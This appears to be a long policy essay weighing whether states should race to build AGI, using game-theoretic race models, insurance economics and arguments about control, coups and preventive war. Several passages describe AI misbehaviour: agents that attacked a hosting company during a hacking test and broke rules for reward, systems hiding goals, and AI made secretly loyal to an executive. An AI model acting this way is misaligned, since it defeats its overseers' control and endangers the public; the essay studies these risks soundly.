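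The Center on Long-Term Risk ranks conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected sources of s-risks. It suggests that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI systems or by people using them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The ranking is partly a judgement about where work would do the most good, so it doesn't establish that conflict is a worse outcome than tyranny. In later work, the center puts several risks of deliberately caused suffering among the largest, a category that includes a sadist's rule as well as a carried-out threat.

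MacAskill warned that threats, if carried out, could make the whole future worse than nothing. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* expresses moderate hope about trade between people with different values, but only if s-risks are set aside, a condition it calls "a big caveat".

A bid for dominance makes conflict more likely because it threatens the other side's future security. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, draws on game theory and international relations, among other fields, to look for ways of avoiding conflict between advanced AI systems. In a discussion of the agenda, published as a series of posts by the Effective Altruism Foundation, one of its authors explains why a state might attack even when peace would be better for both sides. A rival that is growing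 stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it won't exploit its strength later, so the weakening state may prefer to fight while it still can. This can happen even when both sides have complete information and can divide what they are fighting over, so good information alone does not guarantee the bargains that Tomasik hoped for.

Cruel or fanatical rulers make this problem worse. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent leaders to make threats more readily, bargain less and ignore warning signs in an AI project. Fanatics' threats are also easier to believe than their promises, because people they regard as evil have little reason to trust them. So a rival's cruelty is a reason to fear provoking it as well as losing to it.

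Tomasik applied these concerns to AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He expects governments to take over AI development eventually, or at least to work closely with the companies, because AI is militarily important. He accepts that whoever builds the first AGI could take over the world, but he sees this as a reason against racing rather than for it.

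Tomasik argues that hostility makes governments more likely to skimp on safety, treat AI as a weapon and make errors of judgement. It could also affect the AI's values. One proposal of the time was to give an AI the values that humanity would hold if people knew more and thought longer. Tomasik doubts that a country in a cold war would agree to include its enemy's values. An AI built in that climate might keep its makers' hatred long after the war ended. He also thinks conflict would make totalitarian uses of AI more likely. If he is right, racing to prevent a rival's tyranny makes tyranny more likely overall, including at home.

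He thinks everyone could gain, and suffering could fall, if all sides went more slowly. He is less sure about some of the mechanisms. For example, rival teams can't share what they learn about safety, but they don't share what they learn about building more capable AI either, so secrecy might also slow them down.

Tomasik's case is weakest on whether states would cooperate. He quotes the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from pursuing a military technology it really wanted and was able to develop. But Tomasik also points to bans on biological and chemical weapons and on blinding lasers. He thinks the best hope may be a world government, which would have no rival to race. By Caplan's estimates, however, a world government would make lasting tyranny much more likely, so trying to reduce conflict this way may increase the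 danger that Althaus and Baumann describe.

Secure dominance could also end conflict between states, since nobody would be left to make serious threats. A settlement between several AI-armed powers would leave that danger in place for as long as the settlement lasted. But a state has to get through the race before it is secure, and its rival has the strongest motive to attack just before the race is decided. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes designing AI systems to be more cooperative, which would help whether one power dominated or several remained.

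### What each ranking recommends

The table adds to the earlier worked example a small chance of a war in which AI-armed powers carry out their threats. Its three right-hand columns give invented amounts of suffering under three rankings, so a lower total is better. The rankings give no weight to happiness and include no risk aversion.

| Outcome | Bid | Settlement | Tyranny worst | Tyranny worst, AI-run world also bad | Conflict worst |
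|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dominance | 50% | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Settlement holds | 0% | 74% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AI disaster | 35% | 5% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Rival lock-in | 10% | 20% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| War with carried-out threats | 5% | 1% | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| **Expected suffering under the bid** | | | 15 | 29 | 32.5 |
| **Expected suffering under the settlement** | | | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 |

If tyranny is the worst outcome and an AI disaster means a quiet extinction, the bid is clearly better, largely because its 35% chance of killing everyone counts for nothing. The settlement is better if an AI disaster scores above about 31, whether because machines would create suffering or because the deaths matter in themselves. It is also better if war scores above 280 and the AI disaster stays at 0. A suffering-focused case for dominance therefore has to assume that the rival is cruel, that an AI disaster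 would be fairly harmless, and that conflict is either unlikely or much less terrible than the Center on Long-Term Risk fears.

The score of 5 assumes that a lasting settlement also prevents extreme cruelty inside the rival's borders. If the two sides share AGI and a cruel regime does as it likes with half the world, the score might be 50, and the bid would be better under all three rankings. An agreement that limits AGI is safer on this count because it denies the regime the tools for permanent or large-scale torture. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatics who held just 1% of the reachable universe could still cause astronomical suffering. But it also warns against trying to disempower them at all costs, because that would risk conflict.

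The score for the state's own dominance needs the same scrutiny. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist recalls the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and one million people. Western powers, including the United States, encouraged the killers and supported them with intelligence. The sociologist argues that seeing the Cold War as a struggle for survival let liberal states suspend their own norms. A co-author of the essay agrees that the United States bears substantial responsibility but blames a fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles. He adds that democracies have a free press, courts and elections to expose and correct such crimes, and that the United States eventually declassified the relevant documents.

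That correction came too late for the people who were killed, and a state with lasting dominance would face less outside pressure to correct itself. The worst-case argument for racing closely resembles the belief that excused the killings, which was that the enemy's victory would be so terrible that any means of preventing it were justified.

Much of the suffering under a friendly government would have nothing to do with enemies. The essay calls factory farming, which kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, and democracies practise it too. A free society might also create digital workers without checking whether they can suffer. The amount of suffering depends on a society's size as well as its cruelty. Suppose the winning democracy spread until it had a million times today's population, with one person in a thousand living in misery.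 It would then contain 2,000 times as many miserable people as a tyranny that stayed on Earth and made half of today's population miserable. Even in the first ranking, which favours racing most, the bid for dominance stops being better once own dominance scores above about 23, less than a quarter of the suffering under the rival.

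## How fear of the rival changes racing and safety

Fear of a rival can change the odds that a bid for dominance ends in an AI disaster, as well as the value of making the bid. The worked example kept those odds at 35% however much the state feared its rival, but a frightened government would probably take more risks. The more it dreads losing, the more reason it has to skip tests that would slow it down, and a rival with the same fear has the same reason.

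### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work has often extended. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety); s no longer stands for the value of a settlement. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. Capability usually decides the race when µ is large, but a weak team can win by neglecting safety when µ is small.

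After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all the teams are in the same position. The solution is then a level of safety that no team would want to change while the others kept to it. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

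- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Whoever wins succeeds with probability s, so winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), which is se. The gain is ε·se/µ.
- The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The loss is ε/n.

The team has no reason to move when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(en).

This applies when µ is below en. Otherwise the loss is at least as large as the gain even at full safety, and every team takes full precautions.

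With two teams and µ = 1, the risk of disaster is 0% at an enmity of 0.5 and 50% at an enmity of 1. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 80%. If µ doubles to 2, the risk for two teams with an enmity of 1 falls to 0%, because cutting corners no longer gains them enough.

In these examples, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is zero if the two teams know nothing about capabilities, about 56% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each also knows the other's. A team has reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or to hurry if it is leading and sees a rival close behind.

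### When the rival's success is worse than a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmities above 1 as "beyond the scope" of their paper, but those are the ones that matter here, because a state that most fears its rival would rather see an AI disaster than the rival's success. The derivation for teams without information still works above 1, so the last three rows below extend the model to larger values, again with two teams and µ = 1.

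| Enmity | Own success | Rival's success | AI disaster | Value of racing | Value if both keep full safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 17% | 17% | 67% | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 83% | −0.083 | −0.5 |

At an enmity of 1.5, the race cuts the rival's chance of success from 50% to 17%, but it cuts the team's own chance by the same amount and raises the chance of disaster from zero to about 67%. Each team's expected utility is 0.083, compared with 0.25 if both had kept full safety.

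Neither team can maintain full safety alone, though. If one team tries, the other does best by cutting its own safety to two-thirds, which raises its expected value from 0.25 to about 0.41 and leaves the safer team with about −0.04. Both teams would gain from a safety agreement but would be tempted to break it.

At an enmity of 2, mutual safety no longer benefits either team, because each considers a disaster exactly as good as an even chance of either side winning. Above 2, each team prefers the race because it would rather face a probable disaster than a safe contest it may well lose. An agreement on safety alone cannot help such rivals, even with perfect enforcement. A settlement that prevents either side from gaining dominance could still help, because it removes the outcome they dread.

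Enmity depends on K, the earlier measure of how bad rival lock-in is, and on how likely lock-in is. If a rival's success always led to lock-in, enmity would be K + 1, and it falls as lock-in becomes less likely. Suppose K is 4 and a rival's success without lock-in is worth 0.5. With a 36.5% chance of lock-in, enmity is about 2.1 and the risk of disaster is 77%. With a 12.5% chance, they fall to about 1.06 and 53%. Doubts about whether a rival's rule could become permanent are therefore also reasons to race more carefully.

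The worked example changes a good deal if fear affects safety. In the original example, the bid became better than the settlement when the state gave rival lock-in a weight above 1.25. We can make a rough check by letting the formula set the level of safety while keeping the two sides' chances of success in the ratio of 55 to 10. The check is rough because the formula assumes evenly matched teams. The bid then becomes better only at a weight of about 3.2, where it has an 88% chance of ending in an AI disaster. The state's own chance of success is about 10%, and the rival's is below 2%. A very fearful state might still choose the bid, but most of its gain would come from the likelihood that nobody ruled at all, rather than from its own chance of dominance.

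The model's finding that secrecy makes the race safer reverses at high enmity. When both teams know everything, the leader chooses the highest safety level that its rival would not try to undercut. At an enmity of 1, the rival is already willing to drop all its precautions, so the risk stays at 67% however much more enmity grows. For teams that know nothing, the risk keeps rising and passes 67% once enmity exceeds 1.5.

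### Racing as self-protection

Every team in this model maximises its expected payoff, so any caution has to be in the payoffs already. Insurance economists have studied caution more directly. In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich survey research on self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller, as a sprinkler system does in a fire. Racing for AGI is a form of self-protection. More risk-averse people always want more self-insurance, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed that they don't always want more self-protection. Whether they do depends largely on how likely the loss is.

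Suppose a person with wealth of 10 might lose 8, and paying 1 would cut the chance of that loss by 15 percentage points. The payment reduces the average loss by 1.2, which is more than the 1 paid, so a risk-neutral person always pays. A person with logarithmic utility, a common form of concave value, doesn't always pay. The table gives the certain wealth that this person would value as much as each gamble.

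| Chance of loss | Average wealth without paying | Average wealth after paying | Sure equivalent without paying | Sure equivalent after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, cut to 5% | 8.4 | 8.6 | 7.25 | 8.06 |
| 90%, cut to 75% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.35 | 1.73 |

Anyone who pays and still suffers the loss has 1 left instead of 2, and on a logarithmic scale that drop is more than six times as bad as a fall from 10 to 9. The protection easily outweighs this harm when the loss is unlikely, but not when the loss is likely. Someone with logarithmic utility would pay up to about 1.58 to cut the chance of loss from 20% to 5%, but only about 0.52 to cut it from 90% to 75%. A risk-neutral person would pay up to 1.2 for either cut.

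This person pays when the initial chance of loss is below about 38%. If the value function curves more sharply, with value proportional to −1/wealth, the limit falls to 25%. With value proportional to −1/wealth², the limit is just under 20%, so even cutting the chance from 20% to 5% is no longer worth the price. The payment is worthwhile for every risk-averse person only when it removes the danger completely, as it does at an initial chance of 15%.

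Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (1999) studied the general problem in *Should More Risk-Averse Agents Exert More Effort?*, using the example of whether more risk-averse drivers should drive more cautiously. According to Courbage and colleagues, they found that greater risk aversion increases self-protection if and only if the initial probability of loss is below a threshold that depends on the person's value function. Dionne and Eeckhoudt had already found that the threshold is exactly one half for quadratic utility. Reducing the probability of loss makes the outcome less variable if that probability is below one half, but more variable if it is above, because a near-certain loss becomes less certain.

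Prudence matters as well as risk aversion. Economists call people prudent if uncertainty about the future makes them want to keep more in reserve. Courbage and colleagues cite a finding by Eeckhoudt and Gollier that, when the chance of loss is around one half, a prudent person spends less on self-protection than a risk-neutral one. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, looked for conditions under which cautious people certainly spend more. If a person with logarithmic utility has 9 left after paying and might lose 8 of it, their condition holds only if the remaining chance of loss is at most about 5.6%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it shows how small the danger may have to be before caution clearly favours paying. Li and Dionne remark that very few risky situations have a chance of loss of one half or more, but a race between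 two equal powers is one of them.

### The likely winner and the likely loser

To race, a state might give up defence money, goodwill abroad, or the rival's willingness to show mercy. If it is likely to win anyway, caution can be a reason to give up more to make sure, but if it is likely to lose, caution can be a reason to save what would help it live under the rival. The argument that a lagging country should race because losing would be disastrous therefore applies to the case where self-protection theory supports racing least.

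The rival's response could also make the payment useless. Suppose two equal states each have wealth of 10 and a 50% chance of losing 8. Either can pay 1 to shift 15 percentage points of that risk onto the other. Two risk-neutral states will both pay, so their payments cancel out and each expects to end up with 5 instead of 6. Two states with logarithmic utility are cautious enough to avoid this race without a treaty. Each will refuse to pay whatever the other does, because paying would leave it with 1 instead of 2 after a defeat, and that outweighs the benefit of a lower risk.

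The most important limit of this analogy favours racing. The logarithmic person refused to pay at 90% because paying would have made the worst case worse. But a state can race by cutting safety instead of spending its reserves, which raises the chance of an AI disaster. If it fears the rival's rule more than a disaster, it doesn't regard this as making its worst case worse, so it lacks the logarithmic person's reason to hold back.

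The simple model treats the payment and the possible loss as simultaneous, but a state pays for a race years before it knows the result. Courbage and colleagues describe work by Menegatti in which the payment comes first and the danger later. In that case, a prudent person with a one-half chance of loss spends more than a risk-neutral one, which reverses the earlier finding. The extra effort reduces wealth in the safe period and raises expected wealth in the dangerous one.

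### When the loser suffers the winner's failure

In the self-protection example, the person who pays can avoid the loss, but an AI disaster also harms those who stayed out of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) centres on this shared harm in a model where two states decide when to deploy AGI.

Let π be the chance that the AGI works, V its value to the state that deploys it, I the cost of deployment and D the harm that a disaster does to each side. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are

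- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected harm from a disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, no matter how large D is. Suppose π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 500. A state would rather lead than follow once V is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 137.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper limit to 262.5 but doesn't change the lower one, so a worse disaster does not deter states from leading and widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

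A state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has even more reason to go first. Tan calls the extra gain a saviour premium, which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. In this example, a state that believes its AGI is 10 percentage points more likely to work gains 50. Such a state becomes more eager to deploy as its fear of a disaster grows. If each state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's, both will rush to deploy.

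Tan's conclusion seems to contradict the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a worse disaster makes teams more careful. They define enmity as a team's loss from a rival's success divided by its loss from a disaster, both measured relative to the team's own success. If a team's own success is worth 100, and a rival's success and a disaster are both worth 0, enmity is 1 and the risk of disaster with two teams is 50%. If a disaster is instead worth -100, enmity falls to 0.5 and both teams take full precautions.

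In the older model, a team that takes more care makes a disaster less likely if it wins, whereas the follower in Tan's model can't reduce the risk by waiting, because its rival deploys anyway with the same chance of failure. Tan acknowledges that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose whether to race at all, allows stable cooperation when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. His own model starts with the race already under way. Treating the risk as the same either way is correct for a state that is sure its rival will deploy regardless, but not if waiting might persuade the rival to wait too.

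The worst outcome for Tan's follower is always the disaster, not the rival's success. Suppose that living under a successful rival lowers the follower's payoff by a further T. The value of AGI at which a state prefers to lead then falls from 12.5 to 12.5 − T. If T is above 12.5, the state will deploy an AGI that is worth nothing to it, just to keep the rival from deploying one. Fear of the rival therefore changes the state's decision in a way that fear of the disaster does not.

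### Races that leave room for restraint

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win against a pausing rival, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, compared with none for a pausing state that wins. Each state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C if there is a disaster.

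The model has four possible patterns. If both states dread a disaster enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they dread it somewhat less, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. If they dread it less still, both race. In the fourth pattern, one state has a clear lead and pauses, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

W and C affect the choice only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is enmity on the older scale. The paper's formulas therefore give the highest enmity at which a state will pause. The figures below use the paper's setting for low technological uncertainty. They compare two equal states with two unequal ones, where the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

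| | Equal states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 0.39 | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

The figure of 1.62 is an extrapolation, because Roussel and colleagues cap W at 1, which also keeps enmity in their model from exceeding 1. It suggests that a leader might agree to pause even if it would prefer a disaster to the rival's victory, provided the rival really paused. The laggard is the obstacle to a pause, because it wins only 12% of the time if both pause, and racing has no downside for it unless it wins. This is the opposite of the self-protection result, in which a likely loser had the most to gain from holding back. The results differ because the laggard in this model gives up safety to gain speed and keeps its reserves.

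In this model, states that pause are still racing, but carefully, and one of them still wins the prize. A state that is behind and fears its rival's victory therefore gains less from a pause than it would from a settlement with no winner. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

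States can also watch each other and respond, which a model with a single choice leaves out. In September 2026, after Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier" so that safety work could catch up, Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that can change speed at any moment. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that knowledge, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

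In the model, whether firms race depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. If the danger is low, they race. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, joint racing is no longer stable, but pacing is. The leader's pause helps because it directly lowers the risk that both firms face. Suppose joint racing would raise each firm's profits by 4% a year and safety advances at half the top speed of development. Pacing together then pays each firm at least as much as racing together once the effective risk of disaster reaches 2% a year. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

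Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the firms in their model always earn some profit while they survive, even when they are far behind, so neither ever prefers a disaster to the other's lead. One of their arguments relies on this, because a firm can risk pausing partly because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster. A state can't count on that if its rival would rather everyone lose than the state win.

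*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game with a similar pattern. When players must always develop safely or always unsafely, only unsafe play is stable if the maximum risk is below about 51.5%, and only safe play is stable above about 92.1%. Between those values, both are stable. In this game, a safe player keeps its payoff even if the unsafe player suffers a disaster. If the winner's disaster wiped out both players, the 92.1% limit would disappear and mutual unsafe play would be stable at any risk short of certainty, as in Tan's cancellation. Mutual safe play would also remain stable above about 51.5%, so a shared disaster would not make the race inevitable.

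The experiment's main finding, given in the paper's title, fits the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model better than the likely loser in the self-protection example. Governments have more to lose than players in an experiment, but they may also find it hard to accept second place.

### What the models can show without data

These models show that, under their assumptions, the prospect of a terrible disaster can deter states from racing but doesn't always, however terrible the disaster. It depends on whether one side's restraint would lower the risk. The models also show that two sides can make each other more reckless even if neither wants a disaster.

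*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which rivals cut alignment work to the minimum viable level. That conclusion follows largely from its assumptions that states value relative capability over absolute safety and that alignment slows progress.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the enmity between two governments or the µ of AGI development. The choice of µ also matters a great deal, since changing it from 1 to 2 cut the two-team risk at an enmity of 1 from 50% to zero. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Those answers concern AI in general, so they can't be used to estimate how much of the danger comes from racing or how much a pause would remove. Judging how well developers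 can control real systems requires other kinds of evidence.

Of the missing quantities, the speed a state could gain by skipping safety tests would be easier to estimate than enmity. Developers know roughly how many weeks a test adds to a release. But a government that wants concessions has reason to exaggerate how far it would go to stop its rival, and one that wants an agreement has reason to play it down.

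## Whether winning avoids the worst outcome

The worked example valued the state's own dominance at 100, as if winning the race would leave the state safe and free. But the winner might lose control of its AI, or its own leaders might use the AI to make themselves permanent rulers. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the race ended. Fear of permanent tyranny is a reason to race only if racing makes permanent tyranny less likely, and any of these risks could mean it doesn't.

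### Controlling the AI that wins

Amodei's entente assumes that the democracies can control the AI that gives them their lead. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replies that nobody has a convincing plan for controlling AGI, so the contest is a suicide race rather than an arms race. He thinks building AGI would be crazy even for someone who considered permanent tyranny far more likely than extinction. He argues that both sides could keep building powerful AI tools they know how to control, while nuclear deterrence continued to stop either from conquering the other.

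Tegmark's reply to the worst-case argument is weak if the rival is certain to build AGI and very strong if the rival would have held back. Suppose that anyone who builds AGI soon has a 40% chance of controlling it, and that failing to control it is a disaster for everyone. A rival that built AGI could then rule permanently at most 40% of the time, because it too would need an AI it could control. If the rival is certain to build AGI, a state that gets there first replaces a 40% chance of the rival's permanent rule with a 40% chance of its own dominance, and the chance of disaster stays at 60%. If the rival would have held back, the state creates the entire 60% chance of disaster by building AGI.

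Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a state's own interest even if it is likely to win. Besides losing control of AGI, they consider misuse of an AGI that obeys, a war started by a frightened rival, the collapse of society after a series of smaller disruptions, and people gradually handing their decisions to AI because their competitors are doing so. Technical research on making AI do what its makers intend would directly address only the loss of control. These dangers also continue after the race, because a later, more capable system can fail even if the first one didn't. If each new generation of AI had a 2% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape in ten generations would be about 18%.

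Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions that make a race seem necessary also make it extremely dangerous. They think a lead gives a state a decisive military advantage only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up. At that speed, methods that controlled one system might fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be the worst kind to lose control of.

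Slower AI progress would make control easier, but it would also make winning the race less valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but a lead of one level might not be enough. A rival's victory would be less frightening for the same reason, so slow progress would remove much of the hope and fear that drive the race.

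Existing systems provide some evidence about control. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident also shows that a leading developer can fail to contain its agents. But it is only indirect evidence about AGI, because breaking rules for reward is different from trying to rule anyone, and the developer survived to study what had gone wrong. Failures of this kind may help developers make later systems safer, but a developer that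 lost control of AGI might not get another chance.

### Spending a lead on safety

Defenders of racing reply that only a state with a lead can pause for safety research without risking defeat, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be ahead. Researchers may also need advanced AI to learn how to control it, both as something to study and as a research tool. If so, slowing down early would achieve less than it seems.

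However, racing also takes time away from safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one arrives. If a careful programme would take four years and a race takes two, a six-month pause near the end recovers only a quarter of the lost time. Those six months might still be worth more than the two lost years if AI could by then do most of the safety research, but a state would have to decide whether to race before knowing if AI could do this.

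Laws and institutions may be harder to speed up than research. A legislature needs time to debate, and the public can't debate a project that the government keeps secret. More capable AI would do little to help two governments trust each other.

A state must also be able to stop development when it finds a problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range its developer can handle. Much safety research tests whether a system is about to leave that range. These tests are of little use to a state that feels unable to stop, whatever the results. Only a large lead solves this problem, and nobody who enters a race can be sure of getting one.

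The government would also have to be willing to use its lead this way. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

Fear of a rival could make any government less cautious. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the first atomic test, before which the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. Katzke and Futerman recall that Compton also said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

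### Tyranny at home

Even if a state kept control of its AI, its people could still lose their freedom. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do all their jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

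Forethought describes several ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. An army might replace its soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. The robots might then follow an illegal order. A company's chief executive could secretly tell AI workers to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until it reached the army's machines. Researchers have already built AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. A few officials or executives might also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons or plan a takeover. They might not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out.

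After a coup, the new rulers could replace even their closest allies with machines and use AI to pursue their goals indefinitely. If their country had a large and lasting lead in AI, they might also gain control of the rest of the world, whereas a coup in an ordinary democracy leaves other countries free.

Racing makes such a coup more likely. Forethought thinks the risk is significantly higher if only one project is at the frontier, and expects military competition to rush AI into use before adequate safeguards exist. Katzke and Futerman add that a racing state would have to work quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

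Defenders reply that democracies have checks and balances, and Aschenbrenner hopes to rely on the wisdom of the framers of the American constitution. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance as long as the United States stayed liberal and democratic, but they doubt that it would. Courts and legislatures can restrain a president because no small group can overpower everyone else, but the people who controlled a superintelligence might be able to.

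Forethought is more hopeful and thinks countermeasures could make the risk of a coup very low if work on them starts immediately. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Developers could check their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best models with several independent groups. A powerful leader could remove some of these safeguards, but leaders may never consider a coup if they see no clear opportunity. Forethought also advises governments not to centralize AI development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, but a government that wanted to win a race might do so anyway.

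The defenders' reply is strongest as a comparison between possible winners. An autocrat who wins the race already has power and needs no coup to take it, so permanent tyranny may be much less likely if a democracy wins. But a state that could settle with its rival instead has to know whether seeking dominance makes tyranny less likely than a settlement would.

### Tyranny by anyone

The earlier condition counted only the rival's permanent rule. Someone who fears permanent tyranny for its own sake should count it whoever the tyrant is. Aschenbrenner's reasoning requires this too, because what he fears is a world that can no longer correct its mistakes. The bid is then better when

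K(q_tyranny − p_tyranny) > s·q_free − p_free.

p_tyranny is the chance of permanent tyranny by anyone under the bid, and q_tyranny is the same chance under the settlement. p_free is the chance that the state gains dominance and stays free, and q_free is the chance that the settlement holds and the state stays free. K now measures how bad permanent tyranny is under any ruler.

In the worked example, the state's bid for dominance had a 55% chance of succeeding. The table shows what happens if some of those victories end in permanent tyranny at home, assuming a settlement carries no such risk.

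| Chance that own dominance becomes permanent tyranny | Total chance of tyranny under the bid | Weight on losses above which the bid is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 12.75% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 4 |
| 15% | 18.25% | 11.9 |
| 18.2% or more | 20% or more | none |

The settlement has a 20% chance of ending in rival lock-in. If about 18% or more of the state's own victories would end in tyranny, the bid for dominance is at least as likely as the settlement to end in tyranny, so fear of tyranny cannot justify the bid, however strong that fear is.

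The assumption that a settlement carries no risk at home is optimistic, since a leader could still use AI to seize power after one. If 5% of the settlements that hold end in permanent tyranny at home, compared with 10% of victories, the required weight falls from 4 to about 1.8. Tyranny after a settlement might be less permanent than tyranny after a victory, though, because other states would still have the power to oppose it. An agreement that limited AGI would also deny the state's own leaders some of the tools for a coup, whereas an agreement to share it might give those tools to leaders on both sides.

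Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing looks rational. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence and then either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it chooses the 10% risk. But the example leaves out the risk of tyranny at home. If a United States that kept control of its superintelligence had more than about an 11% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk from racing would exceed 20%.

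### If the rival attacks first

The more convincing a state's bid for dominance is, the more reason its rival has to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that any state close to a monopoly on superintelligence should expect sabotage. Rivals could begin by spying and secretly interfering with the AI's training, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Burying the data centres would make them harder to destroy, but could take three to five times as long as building them normally, and rivals could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the great powers are already in this standoff.

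Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can avoid a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, don't know how close the state is, or expect to win themselves. If the rivals don't understand, they aren't racing, and the state has no need to race. Hiding the project would be difficult because it would use so much equipment and power. If the rivals expect to win, the race is close, and nobody has time for safety. The lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work could therefore provoke an attack.

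His plan has to survive this danger and then succeed. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

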